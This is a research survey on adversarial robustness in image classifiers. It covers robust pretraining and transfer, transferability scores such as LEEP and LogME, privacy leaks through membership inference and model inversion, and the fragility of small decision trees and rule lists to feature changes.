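The best limit was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for the other tasks. Salman and colleagues suspect that the best limit depends on how fine the differences between categories are. For example, if two categories differ only in the brightness of one pixel, by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network that ignores every change up to a distance of 0.5 cannot tell them apart.

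Enlarging the images makes the difference easier to detect. The ImageNet networks take images 224 pixels wide, so each pixel of a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR image becomes a block of about 7 by 7. The two categories now differ by 0.2 in each of 49 pixels, which is a total distance of

$$0.2\times\sqrt{49} = 1.4.$$

The same network no longer has to ignore the difference.

To test this explanation, Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 collections to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy on every collection then varied with the attack limit almost as it did on CIFAR. Resolution therefore seems to explain much of the variation in the best limit, though they do not consider the evidence conclusive. Shrinking an image also removes fine detail that an ordinary network could have used. Robust pretraining will therefore probably help less on tasks that involve sharp photographs and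 subtle differences, as in dermatology, than it did on CIFAR.

### Larger pretrained models

These results are from 2020 and concern networks pretrained on ImageNet. Salman and colleagues found that robust networks kept improving at transfer as they became wider, while ordinary ones levelled off or got worse, so the advantage might grow with size. Later work has mostly studied how to make a classifier resist attacks on the new task, rather than whether robust pretraining improves ordinary accuracy. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* that nearly all widely used pretrained models in public collections have had only ordinary training, partly because robust pretraining takes a lot of computation. Most earlier studies of adversarial fine-tuning nevertheless assumed a robust starting model.

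Zimmerli and colleagues found that larger models and datasets help with ordinary changes in the data. But the title of *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) indicates that fine-tuning on a new task can undo that benefit. These findings concern robustness to distribution shift and do not establish whether adversarial pretraining would make a large model better at new tasks. Kumano's *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026) still described the practical usefulness of robust pretraining as unknown at the scale of modern models.

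### Does resistance to attack carry over?

Higher accuracy on a new task does not make the new classifier resistant to attack. With frozen features there is some reason to expect resistance to carry over. If $w$ holds the new layer's weights for one category, an attack $\delta$ can change that category's score by at most

$$\|w\|\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|.$$

An attack that can hardly move the features can therefore hardly move the score, unless the new layer has very large weights.

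Shafahi and colleagues tested this by training new last layers on unaltered images only, then attacking the resulting classifiers with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below gives the result for classifiers adversarially trained on the new task.

| Old task → new task | Attack limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, with adversarial training on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
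| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.1% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 88.3% | 22.7% | 53.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 68.9% | 15.2% | 29.5% |

Classifiers built the same way from ordinary networks scored practically zero under attack. So some robustness carries over, but only about 40% to 50% of what adversarial training on the new task achieves. An attack stronger than PGD might reduce this robustness further.

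An image model keeps more of its robustness on a new task when that task is similar to the original one. Shafahi and colleagues split CIFAR-100's categories into two halves and adversarially trained a network on one half. They then gave the network a new last layer for each half. Its accuracy under attack was 25.2% on the half used for adversarial training and 15.9% on the other.

Frozen robust features are most useful when data are scarce. With very few images per category, they gave better accuracy and robustness than adversarial fine-tuning on the new task. With more images, adversarial fine-tuning gave more robustness, but it took three times as long and produced classifiers that were less accurate on unaltered images.

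Retraining more of the network risks losing its robustness. Shafahi and colleagues divided a robust CIFAR network into 17 blocks and retrained more and more of them on unaltered images, starting from the output. The network stayed robust when they retrained only the last few layers, but its robustness dropped suddenly when they retrained more. To preserve robustness while fine-tuning the whole network, they used methods from lifelong learning, which help a network retain what it learned earlier. These methods made a robust CIFAR-100 classifier about 2% more accurate without reducing its robustness.

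*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) compared ResNets pretrained with and without labels, and found that the networks most vulnerable to adversarial attacks on ImageNet were generally also the most vulnerable after linear probing on other tasks. The least vulnerable, MoCoV3, lost 54% of its ImageNet accuracy under one attack and 56% of its accuracy on the new tasks. Testing robustness on ImageNet can therefore help a developer choose a pretrained network, at least if its features will be frozen.

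### Making an ordinary model robust during fine-tuning

A developer who starts from an ordinary pretrained model can use adversarial training on the new task. Some earlier researchers thought this could not work well, and one team called robust pretraining "indispensable". Ngnawé and colleagues tried it with six pretrained models on five tasks and found that the usual method often fails. In their more detailed tests of two of the models, training against attacks limited to 1/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by up to 14% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and training against attacks limited to 4/255 lowered it by at least 10%.

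Adversarial training seems to delay learning of the new task, and longer delays came with worse final results. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from the first pass through the training data. With attacks of 4/255, accuracy began to rise after about 10 passes on a collection of varied objects, 25 on car models and more than 30 on aircraft.

Ngnawé and colleagues therefore start with ordinary fine-tuning and then gradually raise the attack limit to its final value. These are some of their results at 4/255:

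| Pretrained model and new task | Fixed limit: unaltered images | Fixed limit: under attack | Rising limit: unaltered images | Rising limit: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, aircraft models | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, car models | 2.8% | 1.6% | 90.9% | 74.1% |
| Swin, dog breeds | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |

The first two rows show that an ordinary model can be a good starting point for a robust one, and that the earlier failures came largely from the training schedule. The result for dog breeds is less clear, because accuracy under attack fell slightly. Ngnawé and colleagues also report average accuracy over all attack limits from zero to the target, and by that measure the rising limit was better for dogs too (48.5% compared with 44.2%). However, this average includes accuracy under weak attacks, which matters little against an attacker who always uses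 the strongest attack allowed.

Adversarial fine-tuning can also lower ordinary accuracy, and developers usually have to repeat it for each task. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) cite an earlier method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their alternative combines two adversarially fine-tuned networks with one trained on unaltered images, and relies on whichever is more confident about an image. They report large gains in robustness from a single round of adversarial fine-tuning, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy on average. But they assume the attacker works from a public pretrained network, and an attacker who targeted the whole combination would be harder to resist.

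### A theorem about robust learning from examples

A model that learns from examples in its prompt doesn't need fine-tuning. Kumano proved, under strong assumptions, that such a model can carry robustness from pretraining to new tasks. The model is a simplified transformer, a type of network that language models also use. It receives $N$ unaltered examples with labels, then an attacked input to classify into one of two categories.

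In every task, the inputs form two bell-shaped clouds of points around opposite centres. The clouds have the same shape each time, but each task rotates them in a random direction, and the model has to work out the rotation from the examples. Kumano showed that if the transformer has enough layers and has trained adversarially on $T$ such tasks, its error under attack exceeds the lowest possible error by at most an amount of the order of

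$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}+\frac{1}{N}.$$

With enough pretraining tasks and enough examples, the model therefore approaches the best robustness any classifier could have. Ordinary pretraining generally cannot achieve this, even with unlimited data.

The reason lies in how the best classifier weighs its evidence. If a direction in the data has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\lambda_i$, it receives a weight of

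$$\frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i+\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the attack's strength. Suppose one direction has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. Without an attack, the weights are 1 and 10. The larger weight makes up for the second signal's small size, so the classifier relies on both signals equally. For an attack of length 0.51, $\tau$ is about 1, and the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1. The classifier now relies mostly on the larger signal, which is harder to reverse.

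In this example, the ordinary weights are right 92% of the time on unaltered inputs and about 1% under attack. The robust weights are right 85% of the time on unaltered inputs and 69% under attack. More data would not remove the seven-point loss on unaltered inputs, because both sets of weights are already the best possible for their purpose. Kumano proved that a loss of this kind can also persist in the general setting.

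Robustness also requires more examples in the prompt. Ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, but robust prediction needs a number proportional to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. Robust prediction therefore needs about ten times as many examples when the input has 100 times as many dimensions.

Kumano also trained six-layer transformers on photographs and tested them on categories they had not seen in training. On Caltech-256, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered ordinary accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

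The results on photographs suggest that the idea works beyond the artificial data, but the theorem covers a narrow kind of flexibility. Its "new" tasks are rotations of one basic task, while real users' tasks differ in many other ways. It also assumes that the attacker alters only the final input, not the examples.

### Predicting transfer without training

Developers can choose from many pretrained models, and fine-tuning them all to find the best one would take a lot of computation. Researchers have therefore proposed scores that predict how well a model will transfer to a new task. Computing these scores requires the task's images and labels but no fine-tuning.

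Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, start by giving the new images to the old classifier, last layer included. Suppose the classifier knows only "cat" and "car", and the new task is to tell dogs from buses. For each image $x_i$, the classifier gives a probability $\theta(x_i)_z$ to each old label $z$. The next step is to calculate how often each new label $y$ goes with each old one, which gives $\hat P(y\mid z)$. The score is the average log-probability that this simple translation gives to the correct new labels:

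$$\text{LEEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(\sum_z \hat P(y_i\mid z)\,\theta(x_i)_z\Big).$$

Here is an example with four images:

| Correct new label | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "car" | Probability given to the correct new label | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.62 | −0.48 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.39 |
| Bus | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.68 | −0.39 |

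The "cat" probabilities add up to 2.0, of which 1.6 comes from dogs, so $\hat P(\text{dog}\mid\text{cat})$ is 0.8. By the same calculation, $\hat P(\text{dog}\mid\text{car})$ is 0.2. The first dog therefore gets a probability of $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1$, or 0.74. The LEEP score is the average of the last column, −0.39. A classifier that gave every image equal probabilities would score −0.69, and a perfect score is 0. The score doesn't depend on whether the old labels make sense for the new images. It would be the same if the classifier had called the dogs "car" and the buses "cat" with the same probabilities.

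*PACTran* (2022) criticises LEEP for using the same images to calculate $\hat P(y\mid z)$ and the score, which makes the score behave like training error. If a classifier with 1,000 old labels confidently gave each of the four images a different one, each assigned old label would go with exactly one new label. LEEP would then be 0, its best possible score, even if the classifier had picked the old labels at random.

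LEEP also needs a classifier with labels, which many models pretrained without labels don't have. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, use only the features. They imagine a linear model that predicts the new labels $y$ from the features $F$ with weights $w$, and calculate

$$p(y\mid F)=\int p(w)\,p(y\mid F,w)\,dw.$$

This is the probability of the labels averaged over all possible weights. The best single set of weights might fit the labels by luck, particularly if there are many features and few images. The average is high only if a good share of plausible weights fit, so it is less prone to this kind of overfitting. LogME is the logarithm of this average, divided by the number of images. The assumed spread of the weights and the amount of noise in the labels are first set by a short calculation. Kaichao You and colleagues report that LogME can be up to 3,000 times as fast as fine-tuning.

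LogME scores features before fine-tuning, so it might overrate robust models. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, robust models had a much larger advantage with frozen features than after full fine-tuning.

### How well the scores work

Researchers usually use Kendall's $\tau$ to compare a score's ranking of models with their real ranking after fine-tuning. It is the number of pairs of models that the score puts in the right order, minus the number it puts in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking has a $\tau$ of 1, a reversed one has −1, and guessing gives about 0. If $\tau$ is 0.6, the model with the higher score is the better one in 80% of pairs. Most of the tests below use a version that gives more weight to the best models.

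Singh, Li and Al Khalil (2025), in *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition*, tested three scores on up to 15 models that had to recognise the stage of an operation from video. LogME ranked the models very well, with a $\tau$ of about 0.83 for both kinds of operation. TransRate, which estimates how much information the features carry about the labels, tended to rank them backwards, with a $\tau$ of about −0.19. But with so few models, random scores would often give a $\tau$ that far from zero, so TransRate may be uninformative rather than reliably wrong.

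LogME's success depended on a few models that were clearly good or bad, and it was little help in choosing among similar ones. When Singh and colleagues removed the three best models for one kind of operation, its $\tau$ fell to 0.24, and when they also removed the three worst, it fell to −0.07. For the other kind, removing just the best model lowered $\tau$ to 0.36.

One of these scores can also do well on the usual benchmark without measuring how well a model suits a task. The benchmark consists of 11 ImageNet models, several of them larger and smaller versions of the same design, and the largest ResNet came first on eight of ten datasets. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) ranked the models in one fixed order, mostly by size, without looking at the new task. This ranking had an average $\tau$ of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of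 the six scores they tested, though the same order would be useless for a different set of models. Differences between scores were also hard to interpret. On pet breeds, a LogME difference of 0.09 could mean an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

The scores also work less well for models not pretrained on ImageNet. In *Benchmarking Transferability* (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025), the average $\tau$ of one score, ETran, fell from 0.562 for ImageNet models to 0.143 for models pretrained on CIFAR-100.

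In August 2026, Claßen, Sourget and colleagues tested seven transferability scores on eight medical tasks in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, and found that the scores' rankings of pretrained models agreed poorly with the real rankings. When they drew several samples of about 27 images each from a breast ultrasound collection, the LogME score ranked a model pretrained on blood cells best for some samples and worst for another.

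The real rankings were unstable too. The same blood-cell model ranked third, sixth or tenth after fine-tuning, depending on the sample. The breast ultrasound test set has 156 images, so one image changes accuracy by 0.6 points, and a few lucky answers can move a model several places. No score can fully predict a ranking that is partly chance, so some of the low agreement comes from the test rather than the scores.

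Claßen and colleagues also point out that the scores only compare pretrained models with each other and don't show whether pretraining helps at all. On three abdominal scan datasets, networks trained only on the new task slightly outperformed every fine-tuned model in the study, although the training set-ups differed.

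## Robustness and security: what robust models give away to attackers

Adversarial training makes an image classifier harder to fool with small alterations. But some attackers want other things from a classifier, such as information about the people in its training photographs, and several studies have found that adversarially trained models give them more help than ordinary ones. These studies involve different kinds of attacker:

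| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct evasion | To make a particular model misclassify an image | The model's weights, or many queries |
| Transferred evasion | The same | A different model to practise on |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a certain record was in the training data | The record and the model's confidence in its answers |
| Model inversion | To see what a category in the training data looks like, such as one person's face | Usually the weights, and a program that generates similar images |

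Adversarial training is meant to stop direct evasion. A model can become safer against that and less safe against one of the others.

### Recognising the training data

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested membership inference on classifiers trained with six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and three trained the network so that its robustness could be certified. The simplest attack predicts that an image was in the training set if the classifier's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Another attack first alters the image, within the limit used in training, to lower that confidence, and then applies a threshold to the result.

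The table gives the share of correct guesses for the most successful attack. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Data | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | Leakiest certified defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | – |
| Yale Face (38 people) | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| Smartphone motion data | 55.4% | 60.1% | – |

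The main cause seems to be that robustness generalizes badly. Under attack, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still gave the right label for 96.1% of its training images, but for only 46.6% of new ones. If an attacker alters each image and guesses that it was in the training set only if the network still labels it correctly, they will be right about 96.1% of the training images and 53.4% of the new ones, or 74.7% on average if there are equally many of each. The attacker doesn't need to alter the images, because the confidence attack on unaltered images was right 74.9% of the time.

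Training against larger alterations made the leak worse. The best attack was right 66.5% of the time with a training limit of 2/255, 72.4% with 4/255 and 75.7% with 8/255. Song and colleagues also retrained both networks without individual training images. This changed the robust network's confidence in the missing images more than the ordinary network's, so each training image had more influence on the robust network.

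The Fashion-MNIST results are an exception. All three certified defences leaked less there than ordinary training did, but they had also learned the task poorly, with accuracies of 75% to 90% on their own training images. When a network responds to its training images much as it does to other images, it leaks little information about them.

A better way to reduce the leak is to make robustness generalize. Song and colleagues added a term to adversarial training that encourages the network to produce similar scores for altered and unaltered images. On Fashion-MNIST, this raised accuracy under attack on new images from 68.1% to 78.7% and cut membership inference from 64.5% to 51.5%, lower than for the ordinary network. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 87.0%. On Yale Face, the same term improved both robustness and privacy, but the network still leaked more than an ordinary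 one. Robustness and membership privacy can therefore improve together, but Song and colleagues leave open whether future defences will avoid the conflict between them.

They also tried dividing the network's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This made the network look less confident without changing its answers, and made the attacks less successful. But an attacker who knows the constant and receives exact probabilities can reverse the calculation.

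All these figures are averages, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with near certainty.

### Turning a classifier back into faces

In a face-recognition model, each category is a person, so successful model inversion produces a likeness of that person.

The simplest method starts with a blank grey image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the score for the chosen category. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, tried this on CIFAR-10 networks. An ordinary network labelled the image "bird" within three steps, but even after many more steps the picture was full of repeating patterns. An adversarially trained network took 1,136 steps to give that label, but produced a clearer picture of a single bird. Ordinary networks have many adversarial examples, and the search reaches one of these long before it reaches anything that looks like a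 bird. Adversarial training makes the attack more effective by removing this obstacle.

A typical bird isn't a secret, and this method works badly on large photographs. Newer attacks use a generator $G$, a network that turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic face. The attacker can use a generator trained on photographs of other people. If $T$ is the face-recognition model and $c$ is the person the attacker wants to see, the attack looks for

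$$\min_z L(T(G(z)), c),$$

which is the face that the model most confidently labels as that person.

Every picture from the generator looks like somebody, so researchers need to check whether it looks like the right person. They train a separate classifier on the same people. The inversion score is the share of reconstructions for which this classifier's top prediction is the intended person.

### Leakage and robust accuracy

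Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, applied this test to three defences against inversion and measured how well each defended network resisted adversarial examples. At the usual limit of 8/255, AutoAttack fooled nearly all the networks on every image, so the researchers used limits between about 12 and 3,100 times smaller. The table below shows some of their results for one type of network, trained on photographs of 530 celebrities. The limit in the third column is about an eighth of one brightness step.

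| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under attack | Inversion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 89.9% | 88.2% |
| BiDO, which penalises dependence between the images and the activations | 92.8% | 84.7% | 78.0% |
| MID, which limits the information reaching the last layer | 95.0% | 77.0% | 39.1% |
| TL-DMI, which fine-tunes only the later layers | 91.1% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

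Torp and colleagues fitted a formula to 18 networks, with and without these defences. It predicts the inversion score from accuracy on unaltered photographs and accuracy under attack at three limits. A linear version had an $R^2$ of 0.93 and a version adapted to percentages had 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. Accuracy on unaltered photographs contributed little. Because the formula has four predictors and was fitted to only 18 networks, the close fit could be partly luck.

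To test whether non-robust features actually cause the privacy, they reversed adversarial training. Their method slightly alters a photograph of one person until the network recognises someone else, then trains the network to give that second person's name. With $y'$ as the second person and $\delta$ as the alteration, the loss is

$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,L(x+\delta,y'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the faint pattern in $\delta$. Torp and colleagues assigned ten networks at random to ordinary training or to this method, which cut the inversion score from 84% to 6.5%.

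The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the correlation, but the resulting networks were extremely fragile. The main network of this kind correctly classified 93.9% of unaltered photographs. When an attacker could change each number in the image by a four-hundredth of a brightness step, its accuracy fell to 11.9%, while an undefended network still scored 96.0%.

The proposed explanation is that robust features look like the data. If a network recognises someone by the shape of their nose and eyes, an attacker can use its gradients to make a generated face look more like that person. The gradients help less if the network relies on a pattern too faint to see, because the generator may be unable to produce the pattern, and a picture that contained it would look no more like the person. The explanation fits the earlier finding that researchers can approximately rebuild images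 from a robust network's activations.

The attack recovers a person's likeness rather than a particular photograph, and much of the detail in a reconstruction comes from the generator. When Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph, the inversion score was still 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a network of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs.

### Memorising without revealing faces

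Many defences are based on the assumption that models leak their training data because they memorise it. Torp and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels, so that each name went with photographs of many different people. The network memorised 99.6% of the shuffled labels, but inversion failed. The average face distance between the reconstructions and the nearest training photograph in their category was 1.25, compared with 0.77 for a network trained with the correct labels.

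This shows that memorising is not enough for inversion to succeed. It is weaker evidence about privacy in general, because a category of randomly mixed people has no common face to reconstruct. The same network would have almost no protection against membership inference. It gave the assigned label for 99.6% of its training photographs and for 0.1% of new ones. An attacker who knew the labels could guess "member" whenever the network's output matched the assigned label and be right more than 99% of the time.

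### Different judges, different answers

None of those 18 networks had undergone ordinary adversarial training. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, applied the published formula to 32 other networks, some of them adversarially trained, and its $R^2$ fell to 0.32.

Part of the problem was weak attacks. Some defences disrupt the gradients that the attacker follows, as the failed defences against adversarial examples did. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times larger. Against a defence called negative label smoothing, which makes the network overconfident, the inversion score rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. The deliberately fragile network still scored only 5.8% under the modified attack, so its privacy was not just the result of a badly tuned attack.

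The other problem was the judge, which is itself a neural network and may miss features that people can see. Smith and colleagues trained a second judge adversarially and tested both judges on the same reconstructions. The last column gives the distance to the nearest training photograph of the same person, as measured by a third network. A smaller distance means more leakage.

| Network | Ordinary judge | Robust judge | Distance |
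|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained, limit of 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarially trained, limit of 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |

The stronger adversarial training roughly halved the leak when measured with the ordinary judge, but nearly doubled it when measured with the robust judge. Smith and colleagues think the ordinary judge misses visible facial structure, but the robust judge may be biased towards reconstructions from networks that rely on the same features as it does. The distances are also inconclusive, because the ranking of the networks changed with the attack. With the original attack, one adversarially trained network leaked more than the undefended one and the other leaked less. With the stronger attacks, the undefended network leaked most, at a distance of 0.712. Asking people to match the reconstructions to photographs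 would be a better test.

Smith and colleagues refitted the formula to the original kinds of network, using the stronger attacks and the robust judge. The refitted formula predicted inversion for the other 32 networks with an $R^2$ of 0.74, compared with 0.60 when they used the old attack and judge. Robustness is therefore a useful predictor of inversion across many defences, though much less exact than the earlier figure of 0.95 implied. Whether adversarial training itself makes faces easier to recover depends on which judge is more accurate.

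These attackers have the model's weights. Torp and colleagues describe *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* (2023) as a study of attackers who don't. It too reports that adversarial training may increase leakage as the training allows larger alterations.

### Robust models as practice targets

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested whether adversarially trained networks make better substitutes for an attacker who can't see the target's weights. They used four small networks to attack eight larger ones, with an ordinary and a robust version of each. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

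| Images | Ordinary targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacked using ordinary substitutes | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Attacked using robust substitutes | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The robust targets were less accurate to begin with, which complicates comparisons between the two columns. But their lower accuracy can't explain the difference between 48.09% and 13.16%, because both figures are for the same targets.

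The size of the changes matters more. The robust networks had trained against changes of up to 2/255, but the transfer test allowed up to 16/255, so its result doesn't show that robust networks fail within the limit they trained for. When PGD had full access to the weights, the robust networks kept between 20% and 41% accuracy at 2/255, whereas ordinary networks usually get almost everything wrong under such attacks. At 5/255, PGD brought all 36 robust networks in the study below 13%. Changes of 16/255 may also be large enough to make the original label wrong for some pictures.

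Within this test, however, adversarial training did not help against a well-prepared attacker. Robust substitutes worked better against both kinds of target, so a sensible attacker would use one. A robust target's accuracy would then be 13.16%, compared with 26.58% for an ordinary target. The attacker doesn't need the target's owner to supply the substitute, because anyone can train or download a robust network.

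Against ordinary targets, the type of substitute mattered as much as how it was trained. Attacks made with the ordinary version of one small network, EfficientNet-B0, reduced the targets' average accuracy to 22.8%. Attacks made with the robust versions of the other three substitutes were weaker, reducing it to between 23.6% and 34.9%.

Awad and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely on the same visible features, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so an alteration that disrupts those features works on many of these networks. This resembles the explanation for inversion. Their evidence is a set of maps made with Integrated Gradients, which can show an object's outline even when a network's weights are random. The maps differ between ordinary and robust networks, which gives the idea some support, but changing the shared features and measuring transfer again would test it more directly.

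### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result. A randomised training method $A$ satisfies the strictest form if

$$P[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[A(D')\in S]$$

for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. The usual way to train a network like this is to limit each example's influence on the weights and add random noise.

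The differential privacy guarantee limits membership inference even if the attacker has the weights. With $\varepsilon=1$, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can correctly flag at most 0.27% of members. The guarantee protects less against inversion. If the training data contain fifty photographs of one person, the model may still learn the person's face even though each photograph is protected separately.

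Lecuyer and colleagues applied the same mathematics to robustness in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). They treat an image as the dataset and its pixels as the records, and add noise to the image or to an early layer. A small change to the pixels can then change the average probability of a label by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and a classifier gives "horse" an average probability of 0.8 and "ship" 0.2, such a change can lower "horse" no further than $0.8/1.65$, or 0.48, and raise "ship" no higher than $0.2\times1.65$, or 0.33. "Horse" remains more probable, so the classifier can certify its answer.

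This guarantee protects the model's prediction from changes to the input but does not hide the training data. Lecuyer and colleagues call their use of differential privacy "completely different and orthogonal" to protecting a training set. Song and colleagues tested this defence too and found that it made membership inference more successful.

Developers can try to guarantee both robustness to altered inputs and privacy for the people in the training data. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) adds noise to protect the training data and derives a robustness bound from the same noise. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) also aims to reconcile differential privacy with certified robustness. In such a model, improving robustness need not weaken privacy.

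Training a network for privacy doesn't automatically make it robust either. Torp and colleagues cite two 2021 studies, by Tursynbek and colleagues and by Boenisch and colleagues, in which aspects of differentially private training made networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Zhang and Bu, who found that differentially private networks can be robust. A hospital that needs both privacy and robustness would have to check that its training method limits each patient record's influence, and separately test the finished classifier on altered photographs.

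## Interpretability and security: small readable models

Users of a readable model can spot flaws like the one in Lipton's pneumonia model. But attackers can read the model too, and a model with only a few rules may be easy to trick. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how well small models keep their training data private and withstand attack.

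### Many nearly equal trees

A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. A sparse tree has few leaves, because training adds a penalty $\lambda$ for each one:

$$\text{obj}(f) = \text{share of errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}.$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a tree with five leaves that gets 30% of cases wrong scores 0.35. Adding a leaf improves the score only if it corrects more than 1% of cases.

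The best tree, $\hat f$, usually has many close rivals. The Rashomon set contains every model whose score is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best:

$$R(\epsilon)=\{f : \text{obj}(f)\le \text{obj}(\hat f)+\epsilon\}.$$

If the best score is 0.35 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the set includes five-leaf trees with 31% errors and six-leaf trees with 30%. The Rashomon set is named after the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, by Xin, Zhong and colleagues, presented a program that finds all these trees. Hsu and colleagues applied it to the COMPAS dataset, which records whether people were arrested again within two years of their release. With $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.01 and a limit on depth, the program found an average of 846,640 trees.

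### How much one tree reveals

Hsu and colleagues measure leakage by mutual information, which is how much seeing the tree reduces an observer's uncertainty about the training data. This can't exceed the information needed to pick out one tree from all the possible ones. With $d$ yes-or-no features, the number of trees with $l$ leaves is at most

$$C_{l-1}\,(2d)^{l-1}\,2^{l},$$

where $C_{l-1}$ counts the possible shapes and the other factors count the choices of questions and predictions. The logarithm of this number grows roughly in proportion to $l \log d$.

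With 20 features and four leaves, there are at most $5\times40^3\times2^4$, or 5.12 million, possible trees, so the tree reveals at most about 22 bits. With eight leaves, the limit is 54 bits. The records of 100 people, with 20 features and a label each, can contain 2,100 bits, so one small tree can't reveal most of that information.

However, the limit doesn't show which facts those 22 bits reveal. It also covers only the tree's questions and predictions, so an owner who publishes how many people reached each leaf reveals more.

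### Breaking a rule list with one change

A rule list is a one-sided tree, in which each rule either gives a prediction or passes the case to the next rule. Here is an invented list for predicting whether borrowers will repay a loan, with its results for 100 people:

| Rule | Prediction | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the borrower has savings | Repay | 36 | 4 |
| 2. Otherwise, if they missed a payment last year | Default | 8 | 32 |
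| 3. Otherwise | Repay | 16 | 4 |

The list is right about $36+32+16=84$ of the 100 borrowers. Suppose an attacker can change one answer for each person. If the 32 defaulters under rule 2 falsely claim to have savings, rule 1 predicts that they will repay. If the attacker changes "missed a payment" to yes for the 16 people under rule 3 who repaid, rule 2 predicts that they will default. Together, these changes reduce accuracy from 84% to 36%. It could fall further, because some people with savings may also have missed a payment, and changing their savings answer to no would move them to rule 2.

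Hsu and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose each rule has one condition and predicts the more common outcome among the people it covers, and the first rule predicts "repay". Changing one feature per person then raises the error rate by at least

$$\frac{n_+-\bar n_+}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people, $n_+$ is the number who defaulted, and $\bar n_+$ is the number of defaulters covered by rules that come before the first "default" rule. In the example, this guarantees an increase of $(40-4)/100$, or 36 percentage points, and the real increase is 48. The theorem as printed in the paper's main text has $n$ in place of $n_+$. That would give 96 points, which is impossible for a list that already gets 16% of cases wrong. The proof in the appendix has the correct formula.

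Hsu and colleagues also tested real trees by attacking every tree in the Rashomon sets for three datasets, one at a time. Changing one feature per person lowered accuracy by at least 60 points for all but one tree. They did not run the same test on large trees or neural networks, so the result shows that small trees are fragile but not that they are more fragile than other models.

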